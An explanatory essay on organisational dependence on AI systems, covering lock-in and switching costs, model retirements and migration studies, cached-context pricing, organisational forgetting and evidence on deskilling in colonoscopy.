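# Why organisations keep AI systems in service: lock-in, lost knowledge and missing substitutes

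## What does it mean for an organisation to depend on an AI system?

An organisation depends on an AI system when stopping the system would do it more harm than it is willing or able to bear. It may keep using a system it no longer trusts, even if it has a month-to-month contract and an administrator's account that can shut out every user in minutes, because the work done with the system would also stop.

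A hypothetical insurance company receives 4,000 letters a month about claims, and twelve clerks read them, sort them and draft the replies. The company then buys a language model service to do this work. Three years later, nine of the clerks have left, the other three sell policies, and the handbook of sorting rules describes products the company no longer offers. Customers have come to expect the same-day replies they now get, and business has grown to 12,000 letters a month. The finance director could cancel the service today, but the company would then have nobody who knows how to answer the 600 or so letters that will arrive tomorrow.

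The insurer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The *provider* is the company that builds the model or system and supplies access to it. *Shutdown* means ending the use of a deployed system, at once or in stages. It requires a technical means of cutting off access, which the insurer has, and the ability to keep working afterwards. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing for businesses, defines a kill switch as any technical means of preventing access to a technology, and says that disconnecting the user is enough when the AI runs in somebody else's data centre. To keep working after a shutdown, the insurer would need a *fallback*, which it does not have. A fallback is a way to do the work while no AI system is running, usually with people or simpler software.

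The professional association ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, security, privacy and governance. It found that 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. These are the respondents' own estimates, and they concern only halting the system. An organisation that can halt a system within an hour may still depend on it to do its work.

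### Four things to depend on

Someone who says that a firm "depends on AI" may mean a particular version of a model, the provider, the application built around the model, or having the task automated at all. An insurer could replace the model version in a few hours but might never manage to undo the automation.

Suppose the provider releases a newer version of the model that reads the letters. Switching may only require someone to change a setting, run a few hundred old letters through the new version and compare the results. It can be harder, because software tuned to the quirks of one version may not work properly with the next. Many deployers had to make this sort of change in June 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, abruptly withdrew two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to its other models continued, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government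 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so customers who could accept a different Claude model did not have to change provider.

An organisation that uses several AI providers can still lose them all at once. On the morning of 3 September 2026, the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed within a short time of one another. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* put the repair time at two to three hours. A deployer that practises *multi-homing*, which means using models from several sources at the same time, can normally move its work to another provider when one fails. That morning, a firm that used only these three had nowhere to move its work. The providers may also have been less separate than their brands suggest. xAI's trouble began with an outage at a computing centre in Memphis run by SpaceX, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from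 SpaceX. It is unclear whether this explains Claude's failure.

The application is everything between the model and the people who use it. In the insurer's case, this includes the screens, the link to the claims database, the reply templates and the access rights. A deployer often buys the application from a third company and may have no contract with the maker of the underlying model. Programmers who used Cursor, a popular coding tool that draws on models from several providers, were in this position on the same September morning. Cursor had problems that its maker attributed to the failures of Claude and xAI's Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

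The remaining dependence is on the automation of the task, which is the same whoever supplies the model. To undo it, the insurer would have to return the letters to human clerks. At the old pace of about 330 letters per clerk per month, it would need 36 clerks, three times as many as it ever had, and no one remains in the department to train them. It would also have to break its promise of same-day replies. So when a firm reports that it can switch systems easily, it has usually shown that it can do without a certain model or provider. That is little evidence that it could do without AI for the task, as it might have to if all the available models shared a fault.

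### Who decides

A deployer that decides to stop using an AI system can choose when to stop and arrange a *phase-out*, a shutdown in stages during which the old system runs until its replacement is ready. Stopping can still be slow. When the Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would stop using Claude, it allowed up to six months for the phase-out.

A provider may also end the use of a model by *retirement*, after which requests to that model fail. Even a deployer that is satisfied with the model then has to move to another by the date the provider sets.

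An authority can also order a system's removal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn partly because of such an order and partly because of how the provider carried it out. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government, which cited national security. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that the directive required the company to suspend access only for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had no means of separating them from its American users, so it disabled both models for everybody. The company complied but called the order a misunderstanding. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and access came back, Fortune (2026) reported. The deployers who lost the models had no part in the government's order or Anthropic's wider shutdown, and no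 time to prepare.

A deployer can protect itself from some of this by using an *open-weight model*, whose parameters it can download and run without the maker's continued consent. Remote kill switches also work poorly on machines in the deployer's own building. But an open-weight model protects only against other people's decisions. It doesn't help an insurer that wants to stop using AI for its letters but has no clerks to write them.

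### Three mechanisms and how they feed one another

Three things keep an organisation using an AI system when it might otherwise want to stop. The first is the *switching cost*, the one-time outlay of money, labour, testing and approvals needed to move to another system. When this is so high that a deployer stays with a system it would not choose afresh, the result is *lock-in*. The second is lost knowledge. Individuals lose the ability to do a task unaided when they no longer practise it, which is called *deskilling*. Organisations lose working knowledge as staff leave, routines lapse and records go out of date, which is called *organisational forgetting*. The third is the lack of a *substitute*, meaning another system that can do the same work at an acceptable quality, is permitted in that setting and is available in time. A substitute must meet all three conditions, so a rival model that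 matches the old one but lacks a regulator's approval is not a substitute for a bank that has to move this month.

Lock-in, lost knowledge and missing substitutes can each make the others worse. Before the insurer can trust a new service with its letters, it must check that the service sorts them correctly, and it needs somebody who knows what correct sorting looks like. The clerks who knew have gone, so the test takes longer and costs more. Because moving is expensive, the insurer keeps its current service for another two years, during which the three former clerks in sales forget most of what they still remembered. And if there is nothing comparable to move to, nobody plans a move, so nobody finds the weak points in the handbook and the database.

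The effect can also go the other way. Having many good substitutes on the market makes losing any one provider less harmful, so a manager may see little point in paying people to stay in practice. The insurer would then be badly exposed to a morning like that of 3 September, even though it was well protected against the retirement of an AI system.

### Indispensability

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this kind of dependence in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that a computer becomes an indispensable part of a structure once it is so enmeshed in the structure's vital parts that nobody can remove it without fatally impairing the whole (quoted in *Eliza's World*, Carr's 2008 essay on Weizenbaum's death). He called this "virtually a tautology", and he was right, because "indispensable" means that the whole cannot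 survive without the part. The statement therefore gives no way to tell whether a given computer has reached that point. Weizenbaum meant it as a reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity may be "an irreversible commitment", even if the people doing so think they are only buying a machine.

In the surrounding chapter, published in Portuguese as *Computadores, Ferramentas, e Razão Humana* (1991), Weizenbaum argued against American managers' belief that the computer had come just in time, since without it the banks could not have found enough staff and the armed forces could not have supplied their troops around the world. He answered that the United States had coordinated much of its industry for the Second World War without digital computers, and that the Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb without them, though its problems probably required more calculation than astronomers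 had done in all of history. If computers had existed in the 1940s, he added, the engineers would have sworn that the bomb was impossible without them.

Weizenbaum argued that the banks would not have collapsed if the computer had not arrived, but that they could not have taken the form they later did without it. He also accepted that chaos might follow if every computer vanished. The need for computers was real by 1976, but adopting them had created it. An organisation that reaches the limit of what its people can handle could also change the task, drop it, or reorganise itself. Weizenbaum's example was welfare, which governments centralised and automated when neighbourhood offices could have run it using human judgement. The large computing apparatus then created vested interests in its upkeep, which obstructed reform even when good reasons for it emerged later.

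The insurer fits this description closely. It operated without the language model before and would have continued to do so, with slower replies and perhaps fewer customers. It cannot now go back to its old department because the company has changed since then.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, which read just as well. He argued that people also came to depend on printing and writing, and were better off for it, so indispensability and irreversibility are not in themselves reasons to worry. This seems a fair reply to a general fear of computers, but it carries less weight for a deployer deciding about one system. Nobody can retire printing on a fixed date or suspend it worldwide with a letter, and a printer who loses one press can buy another. Dependence does little harm when the thing depended on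 is safe and always available, but it becomes a problem when that thing may turn out to be faulty or become unavailable.

### The dilemma of control

Organisations seldom object to a system before it is established, even though that is the best time to object. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, offered an explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology early on, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes from the book. His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been simple to alter, but leaded petrol and smog were impossible to foresee. By the time the damage was plain, change had become very hard. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*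 (Croy, 1996) attributes this difficulty to interdependence, because other technologies develop around the first and changing one then means changing many.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could correct later rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would help. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can also undo quickly and cheaply. In practice this means keeping several options open and, where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, choosing the option with the lower fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. It also favours many small units over a few large ones. Collingridge admitted that this flexibility is generally expensive, not least because it gives up economies of scale.

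Later experience has been better than the dilemma would suggest. *The Social Control of Technology* drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s, and its leading case was nuclear power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that in the decades since, industrial democracies have cut pollution from technologies already in wide use and made civil aviation extremely safe. New technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm, so regulators can know what to look for before the damage occurs. The article concludes that history refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, but that the tension between knowing and controlling is still real and widespread. Deployers are in a similar position. The insurer could not have known which fault its language model would develop, but it could have known on the day it signed that models get retired, that clerks who change jobs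 forget how to do the old one, and that handbooks go out of date.

Croy objected to Collingridge's remedy. Correctability costs money, so somebody has to decide how much of it to buy, and that depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could put a price on monitoring it either. Croy therefore thought that Collingridge could not give up on prediction and keep his advice. Croy proposed, more modestly, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct, and that the case for spending more on them grows as people learn which failures to expect. For the insurer, that might have meant keeping two or three clerks on the letters, at a known yearly cost, to guard against a failure whose date and size it could only guess.

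## What does it cost to move to another system?

Keeping a few clerks practised in the work would protect the insurer against losing AI altogether. If the problem is only with its current language model, the insurer can look for another, but it needs to know what switching would cost. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with banks, telephone companies and software in mind. Their work helps explain how AI providers set prices, and why a provider may be slow to fix a fault for a customer who cannot easily leave.

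### How a switching cost becomes a higher price

Switching costs come from investments that a buyer has made in its current seller and would have to repeat for a new one, as Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) separate learning costs, which a buyer incurs once for each seller, from transaction costs, which it incurs on every move. An insurer that tries a new AI provider and then goes back still has its instructions for the old model, but it may need a new contract and security review.

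Suppose a rival offers to handle the insurer's letters next year for $100,000, and moving would cost the insurer $30,000. Leaving would cost $130,000 for that year, so the present provider can charge up to that amount and keep the customer, even if its service is no better than the rival's. If the rival guaranteed its price for three years, the insurer could spread the moving cost over all three, and it would gain by leaving once its provider asked for more than $110,000 a year.

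Switching costs can also lead the insurer to accept a worse system. If both providers charge 100, it will keep its present system as long as that system's faults cost it less than 30 more than the rival's would.

Providers know about switching costs before they make the first sale. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one customer who will buy twice, and neither can promise a future price. If it costs 100 to serve the customer each time and 30 for the customer to switch, whoever wins the first sale will charge 130 for the second. Both sellers want that later profit, so they cut their first price until it reaches 70. The customer pays 200 in total, which is the cost of serving them twice, so in this model lock-in changes when the customer pays but not how much.

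Klemperer argued that switching costs usually leave customers worse off. Sellers that each have captive customers compete less for one another's, so prices tend to be higher overall, although he conceded that there was little convincing empirical evidence for this. Low introductory prices also mislead buyers. An insurer that compares its clerks' wages with a first-year price of 70 may dismiss clerks it would have kept at a price of 130. The effect is clearest when a seller negotiates with each customer separately. A single public price list gives existing customers some protection, because the provider has to charge them the same as new ones.

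It is hard to say how much AI customers pay to stay with their current system. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that moving work to open-weight models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. The paper interprets this sum as a premium that users pay for reliability, for integration and to avoid migrating. Nobody has split the figure into these parts, so it is at best an upper limit on the share due to switching costs.

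### Less power to complain

A customer who cannot leave has little leverage over a provider. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) explores the possible consequences in a mathematical model of responsible AI. In the model, a provider first decides how much to spend on preventing harm and how far to open its system to inspection. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring costs money and pays off only if proof of a fault gets the deployer some remedy.

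Burnat and Davidson write the share of the harm that a deployer can recover as δ/(1 + s), where δ is the share it could recover without lock-in and s is the switching cost. Lock-in halves the recoverable share when s is 1 and cuts it to a tenth of δ when s is 9. A deployer that can recover so little monitors less and collects less evidence. The regulator needs evidence to impose penalties, so it imposes fewer, and the provider spends less on prevention. The provider still produces whatever documents customers demand before they buy. Burnat and Davidson call this combination of good paperwork and weak prevention "proxy compliance".

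In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing. With s at 9 it is 0.37, and with s at 1 it is 0.27, about a quarter lower. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero, because the evidence no longer depends on the deployer's efforts. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. The formula assumes that lock-in weakens recourse, so the model cannot be evidence for that. It does give a reason to expect more harm from a locked-in system even when the rules and documents stay the same. They offer this as a prediction that others could test, for example by checking whether deeply integrated deployers monitor less.

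### What the deployer has to rebuild

To move to another system, the insurer has to start with its prompts, the written instructions for sorting letters and drafting replies. Its staff will have adjusted them by trial and error until this particular model did what they wanted. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to "transplant". Tailoring prompts to one model also makes it hard to compare systems fairly, a problem that *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes. A rival model tested with the old prompts may look worse than it is. The insurer therefore has to pay for some rewriting before it can find out whether the rival is good enough. It can judge the rival's answers against the old model's, provided it saved those before the old model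 became unavailable.

In *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), staff at the software company Tursio describe how they move to a new model. They run a set of test tasks on it, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they try the current workload. If something breaks, they add it to the tests and start again. Their first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. This is one company's report about itself, but it suggests that a good part of the work in the first migration went into tests that the company could use again.

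Some deployers go beyond prompts and fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. They can take the examples to another provider, but they have to repeat the training because the results don't transfer to a different model.

An organisation that moves to another system may also have to rebuild its connections to other software. Many deployers now use agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and operate other programs to do it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists what these setups involve: coding agents connected to the systems that check and release software, links to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for such links), and the passwords and access rules for each link. It also mentions test suites tuned to one model's behaviour. If the insurer's tests look for a phrase that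 the old model always used when it passed a letter to a human, a rival that does the job well but words this differently will fail them.

People have to adjust too. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, observes that switching becomes costly "both technically and behaviorally". An employee who has checked the model's drafts for two years knows which letters it tends to get wrong. A new model will make different mistakes, and for a while employees won't know where to look for them.

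Finally, the new system may need approval, and rewriting the prompts faster does not shorten that review. Klotz (2026) points out in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that European rules on finance, critical infrastructure and medical devices require certificates and documentation that established software vendors have spent years assembling.

AI may make much of this easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will soon be able to handle a migration from end to end, including matching data formats and testing connections. Lock-in that consisted only of the labour of moving would then disappear, but customers would still be held back by context they cannot export and business partners who refuse to move. The argument seems right for prompts and connections, and Tripathi and colleagues already planned to have a language model rewrite their failing prompts. It is less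 convincing for approvals, where the delay comes from people who have to satisfy themselves that the new system is safe.

### When AI writes the software

The insurer's own programmers probably use AI as well, which creates a further kind of dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) calls it "software production lock-in" in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*. The organisation is tied to the AI models and tools it uses to write and change its programs, rather than to the platform they run on or the company that supplies its computing infrastructure. The procedures its coding agents follow, the background notes it gives them and the methods it uses to check their output all suit one provider. The insurer might own all its claims software and be free to run it anywhere, yet struggle to change it without the coding agent that wrote it.

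Klotz is less worried, because a firm that builds its own software with AI keeps the code and the business rules in it, and several AI providers offer comparable tools. He therefore expects dependence on an AI provider to be easier to escape than dependence on a bought application. Both arguments are theoretical. Klotz's is strongest when the firm's programmers still understand the code, since they can then take it to another tool.

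His argument also assumes that the code itself is portable, which may depend on the model that wrote it. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models programming tasks that needed a service sold by several companies, such as file storage or translation. Ten of the models had ties to a company selling these services, and the other three served as a comparison. When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten used their own company's services significantly more often than the comparison models did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, at 18.8 percentage points.

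The gap for that model grew to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent writing ten-file programs. If its first file used a Google service, later files for unrelated tasks also used one about 90 per cent of the time. Showing the models a list of alternatives sharply reduced the bias of Amazon's Nova Pro but increased that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Catal and colleagues warn that their results do not show intent or explain the cause, which might be the training data. They tested only Python code, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a firm that lets an agent choose its storage and login services could later find that it has a second supplier that nobody at the firm decided on.

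### What happened when providers retired models

In *When the Model Retires* (September 2026), Kim measured migration on a large scale by studying the forced moves that follow a model's retirement. The data came from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Each change is saved as a "commit" with a short message. Kim searched for messages that named a retired model alongside words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026.

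Kim then matched the commits to the retirement dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He kept a commit only if its message named the model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". This filter on direction removed a third of the candidates, mostly commits that moved *to* the model. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down.

Keyword searches can return false matches, so two graduate researchers independently labelled a sample of 300 commits. They agreed closely on nearly every question, but judged only 62 per cent of the commits to be real migrations. Others updated a list of models or mentioned one in passing. These false matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after them, so the raw data understated how often programmers migrated late. In the raw data, 72 per cent of the commits came after the shutdown date,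 and the typical change came 39 days late. Correcting for the false matches raises the estimate of the share that came after the shutdown date to 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 79 to 84.

Kim's summary describes these applications as having already started to fail, but the labels don't fully support this. The two researchers classed 40 per cent of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs of something broken, 45 per cent as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and 14 per cent as tidying up. Roughly a third of all migrations were therefore late repairs. Some failures were easy to miss. After its model was shut down, one application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every input.

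Few projects left their provider when they changed models. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8 per cent moved to a different company and another 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first. Projects that reported breakage were no more likely to leave than the rest. This is consistent with high switching costs, but the figures would be much the same if most programmers were content with their provider and took the successor it recommended.

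The amount of work depended heavily on how the application used the model. Kim sorted the projects by design and counted the files changed and the lines of code added.

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Share after shutdown (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Looks up documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
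| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The last row is based on only 62 cases. In the smaller set that the researchers checked by hand, the three heavier designs needed between 224 and 411 lines, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure. Lines of code also leave out most of what a large deployer would pay for, such as testing, retraining and approvals. Many of these projects seem to have skipped testing, since only 4.5 per cent of the messages mentioned a test suite.

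Programmers often recommend an abstraction layer, a piece of software that sits between an application and the models so that one model can easily replace another. Only 3 per cent of the migrations took place in code that already had one, and 70 per cent of those were late, about the same as the rest. The median fix added 20 lines with a layer and 8 without, although Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller but no more timely. Applications with layers may be larger, in which case only a comparison of similar applications could show whether a layer reduces the work. Experience didn't make projects more punctual either. Among 85 that went through two or more retirements, 73 per cent of the changes were late both the first time and later on, though the later fixes arrived sooner after the shutdown.

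About 43 per cent of the matched commits listed an AI coding assistant as co-author. Cheap labour was evidently available for many of these moves, but most of them still came late. Waiting until something breaks may even be a sensible way for a small project with six lines to change to save attention, but an insurer that receives 600 letters a day could not wait for a failure.

### How much notice helps

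Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice of the retirements in the study, and 89 per cent of the migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, and only 13 per cent of the migrations from it were late.

Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which related the odds of a late migration to the natural logarithm of the notice in days. The coefficient was −1.52, so multiplying the notice by some factor multiplies the odds of being late by that factor raised to the power −1.52. Tripling the notice multiplies the odds by about 0.19, a fall of about 81 per cent. The share of late migrations falls by much less. If nine out of ten are late, the odds are 9 to 1. Tripling the notice lowers them to about 1.7 to 1, which still leaves 63 per cent late.

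With the correction for false matches, the coefficient is −1.36, which means a tripling cuts the odds by 78 per cent. Kim left Google out of the main analysis because it does not publish the dates of its announcements. Adding Google with assumed notice periods gives a coefficient of −0.95, and a tripling then cuts the odds by 65 per cent.

These figures are less precise than they look. There are thousands of commits, but the length of notice varied only between retirements, of which there were about a dozen. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between longer notice and fewer late migrations just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The result also depends heavily on the Assistants API. When OpenAI gave about six months' notice, between 59 and 97 per cent of migrations were late, hardly better than the 79 to 98 per cent for Anthropic's shorter notices. Leaving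 the Assistants API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have led people to plan ahead however much notice they had. Longer notice very probably helps, but it is unclear how much. A better test was due on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI planned to shut down six older models after 184 days' notice, but this was too late for Kim to include.

All the projects were open source, and a company with a support contract and staff on call might do better. Kim could also see only applications that migrated and whose programmers named the old model in the message. The study leaves out projects that their owners abandoned when the model disappeared, so it cannot show what share of applications survived a retirement.

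### Moving a long conversation

Switching providers partway through a conversation can also raise the price of continuing it. A language model does not retain earlier requests, so an application normally sends the whole conversation again with each new question. Providers keep a processed copy of the text, called a cache, and charge much less for the part they have stored. A new provider has no such copy, so it charges the full rate for the whole conversation.

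In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the charges for sending identical histories to two Chinese models: DeepSeek's flash model, which had a stored copy, and Qwen3.8-flash, which did not. The histories were 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Qwen cost about 12 times more than DeepSeek for the shortest history, a premium of 1,225 per cent, and about 25 times more for the longest.

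Lu and colleagues then removed the stored copy from the comparison by sending the history afresh to both companies, and the newcomer was 44 to 47 per cent cheaper. Almost all of the apparent penalty for moving was therefore the discount that the customer gave up by leaving its stored copy behind. A customer who stays also loses that discount if the provider deletes the copy.

The sums are also much less alarming than the ratios. At the list price that Lu and colleagues give for Qwen3.8-flash, reading a history of 200,000 tokens costs two or three US cents, and later questions cost less once the new provider has stored its own copy. A deployer with a million open conversations would notice the bill, but the insurer would not, because its exchanges with a customer run to a few letters. The two models in this pair differed more in waiting time. With the longest history, the new model took 41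 seconds to begin its answer even with a stored copy, while the incumbent took 1.5 seconds. These figures would differ for other pairs of models.

The measurement covers text that the customer holds and can send to anyone. If the current provider has the only copy of some text, such as a long record of past interactions that it used to improve the service, the new system has to start without it.

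## How does an organisation forget how to work without the system?

When the insurer changes provider, it can keep its letters and prompts but not what its twelve clerks used to know, because most of that was never written down. They knew that a customer who reports "a bit of damp" in January may have a burst pipe, and they knew which garages pad their invoices. The company lost this knowledge in steps, none of which looked like a mistake at the time.

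At first the clerks stayed and checked the model's drafts. Checking a draft takes less skill than deciding what a letter calls for, so they began to lose that skill. The company did not replace clerks who left. New clerks used to learn the job by answering easy letters, such as changes of address, beside an experienced colleague, but the model now answered those letters. When the company launched a new travel policy, somebody added two lines about it to the model's prompt but didn't update the handbook, because nobody used it any more. By the third year, nobody was left to train new clerks or to advise a manager who suspected that the model was turning down too many claims for water damage.

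Every step saved money, and the replies kept going out the same day. The insurer would discover its loss of knowledge only when the model stopped or somebody tried to check it.

Deskilling and organisational forgetting can happen separately. The nine clerks who left may now be answering letters just as well for a competitor, but the insurer has still forgotten how to do it. An airline pilot who has not landed by hand for months may have lost some skill, but the airline can restore it because it has simulators, instructors and current manuals. Testing individuals is therefore not enough to show whether their employer could manage without AI.

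Some people never learn the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* contrasts this with deskilling, where people lose a skill they once had, and adds that companies are already hiring fewer novices. An employer can give a rusty expert time to practise, but it can't do this if it never trained one, and the people who could have done the training eventually retire.

Good records prevent only part of the loss. A clerk can write down sorting rules and reply templates. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to recognise a face. A clerk who senses that something is wrong with a letter has this kind of knowledge and passes it on mainly by working beside a beginner.

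### Cases from before AI

Researchers studied organisational forgetting long before language models, mostly in factories and weapons laboratories. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard analysed how much labour Lockheed needed to build each of its L-1011 TriStar airliners. Aircraft makers normally need fewer hours for each successive plane because their workers learn. Lockheed's hours fell at first but rose again after orders slumped in the mid-1970s and the company cut production. A learning curve in which experience only accumulates cannot explain the rise.

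Benkard therefore let experience fade in his model. Each month's stock of experience is the previous month's stock multiplied by a retention rate, plus the planes completed since. He estimated the rate at about 0.96, so Lockheed lost roughly 4 per cent of its experience every month. Over a year, this compounds to a loss of 39 per cent (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61). At that rate, a company that built nothing for three years would keep 23 per cent. The rate for insurance letters is unknown and could be very different.

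He inferred the forgetting from labour hours and could not observe it directly. Layoffs and transfers of workers between jobs are likely causes. Lockheed also moved to a new version of the plane, and he allowed that older experience may have applied to it only partly. The case is instructive because Lockheed became less efficient even though it kept building TriStars throughout the slump and had the drawings and tools.

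In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. Later generations would have the documents but would need to reinvent much of the craft. Weapons designers told them that acquiring the necessary judgement took years of working beside older colleagues. Computer programs only approximated how a bomb behaves, so a designer had to know when to distrust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that countries with considerable information about earlier bombs had generally taken at least as long as the Manhattan Project to build their first. The comparison is rough, since those countries also had to build the plants that make the explosive material, often with less money.

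The United States later tested part of this argument by accident. In the 1980s it had made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. It needed more when it set out to refurbish the warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The nuclear agency had recognised this danger as early as 2000, but it still faced a one-year delay and nearly $70 million in unexpected costs.

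Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the technical cause the same year. Engineers had reconstructed the old process, but the product was not right. They eventually traced the problem to a raw material that had once contained an impurity the finished product needed. Modern cleaning methods removed the impurity. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so even a complete set of their notes would have left it out.

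Lockheed slowed its production and the weapons plant stopped, while the insurer still answers letters every day. This gives the insurer one advantage, because new clerks could learn from its copies of the letters and replies. But the model wrote the replies of the past three years, including any mistakes, and they don't record why a good clerk would have answered differently.

### Unaided work after using AI

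The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that at the end of 2021 introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from before and after the doctors had become used to it.

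In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, working without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same.

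Other conditions also changed in those months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubted that people with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The study gives some support to these doubts, because even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. That difference may be due to chance, but it would also appear if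 fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it as "skill reallocation". They suggested that doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They considered this shift harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the software is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only careful trials could show whether the effect was real.

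A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

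That is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, not much less than the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. A Japanese team led by Okumura had also found no decline over three years at a single centre, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomed this result but noted that the team included developers of the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that does not count the Norwegian trial, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems right. If AI does erode this skill, the effect is too small, or depends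 too much on circumstances, for the studies to agree.

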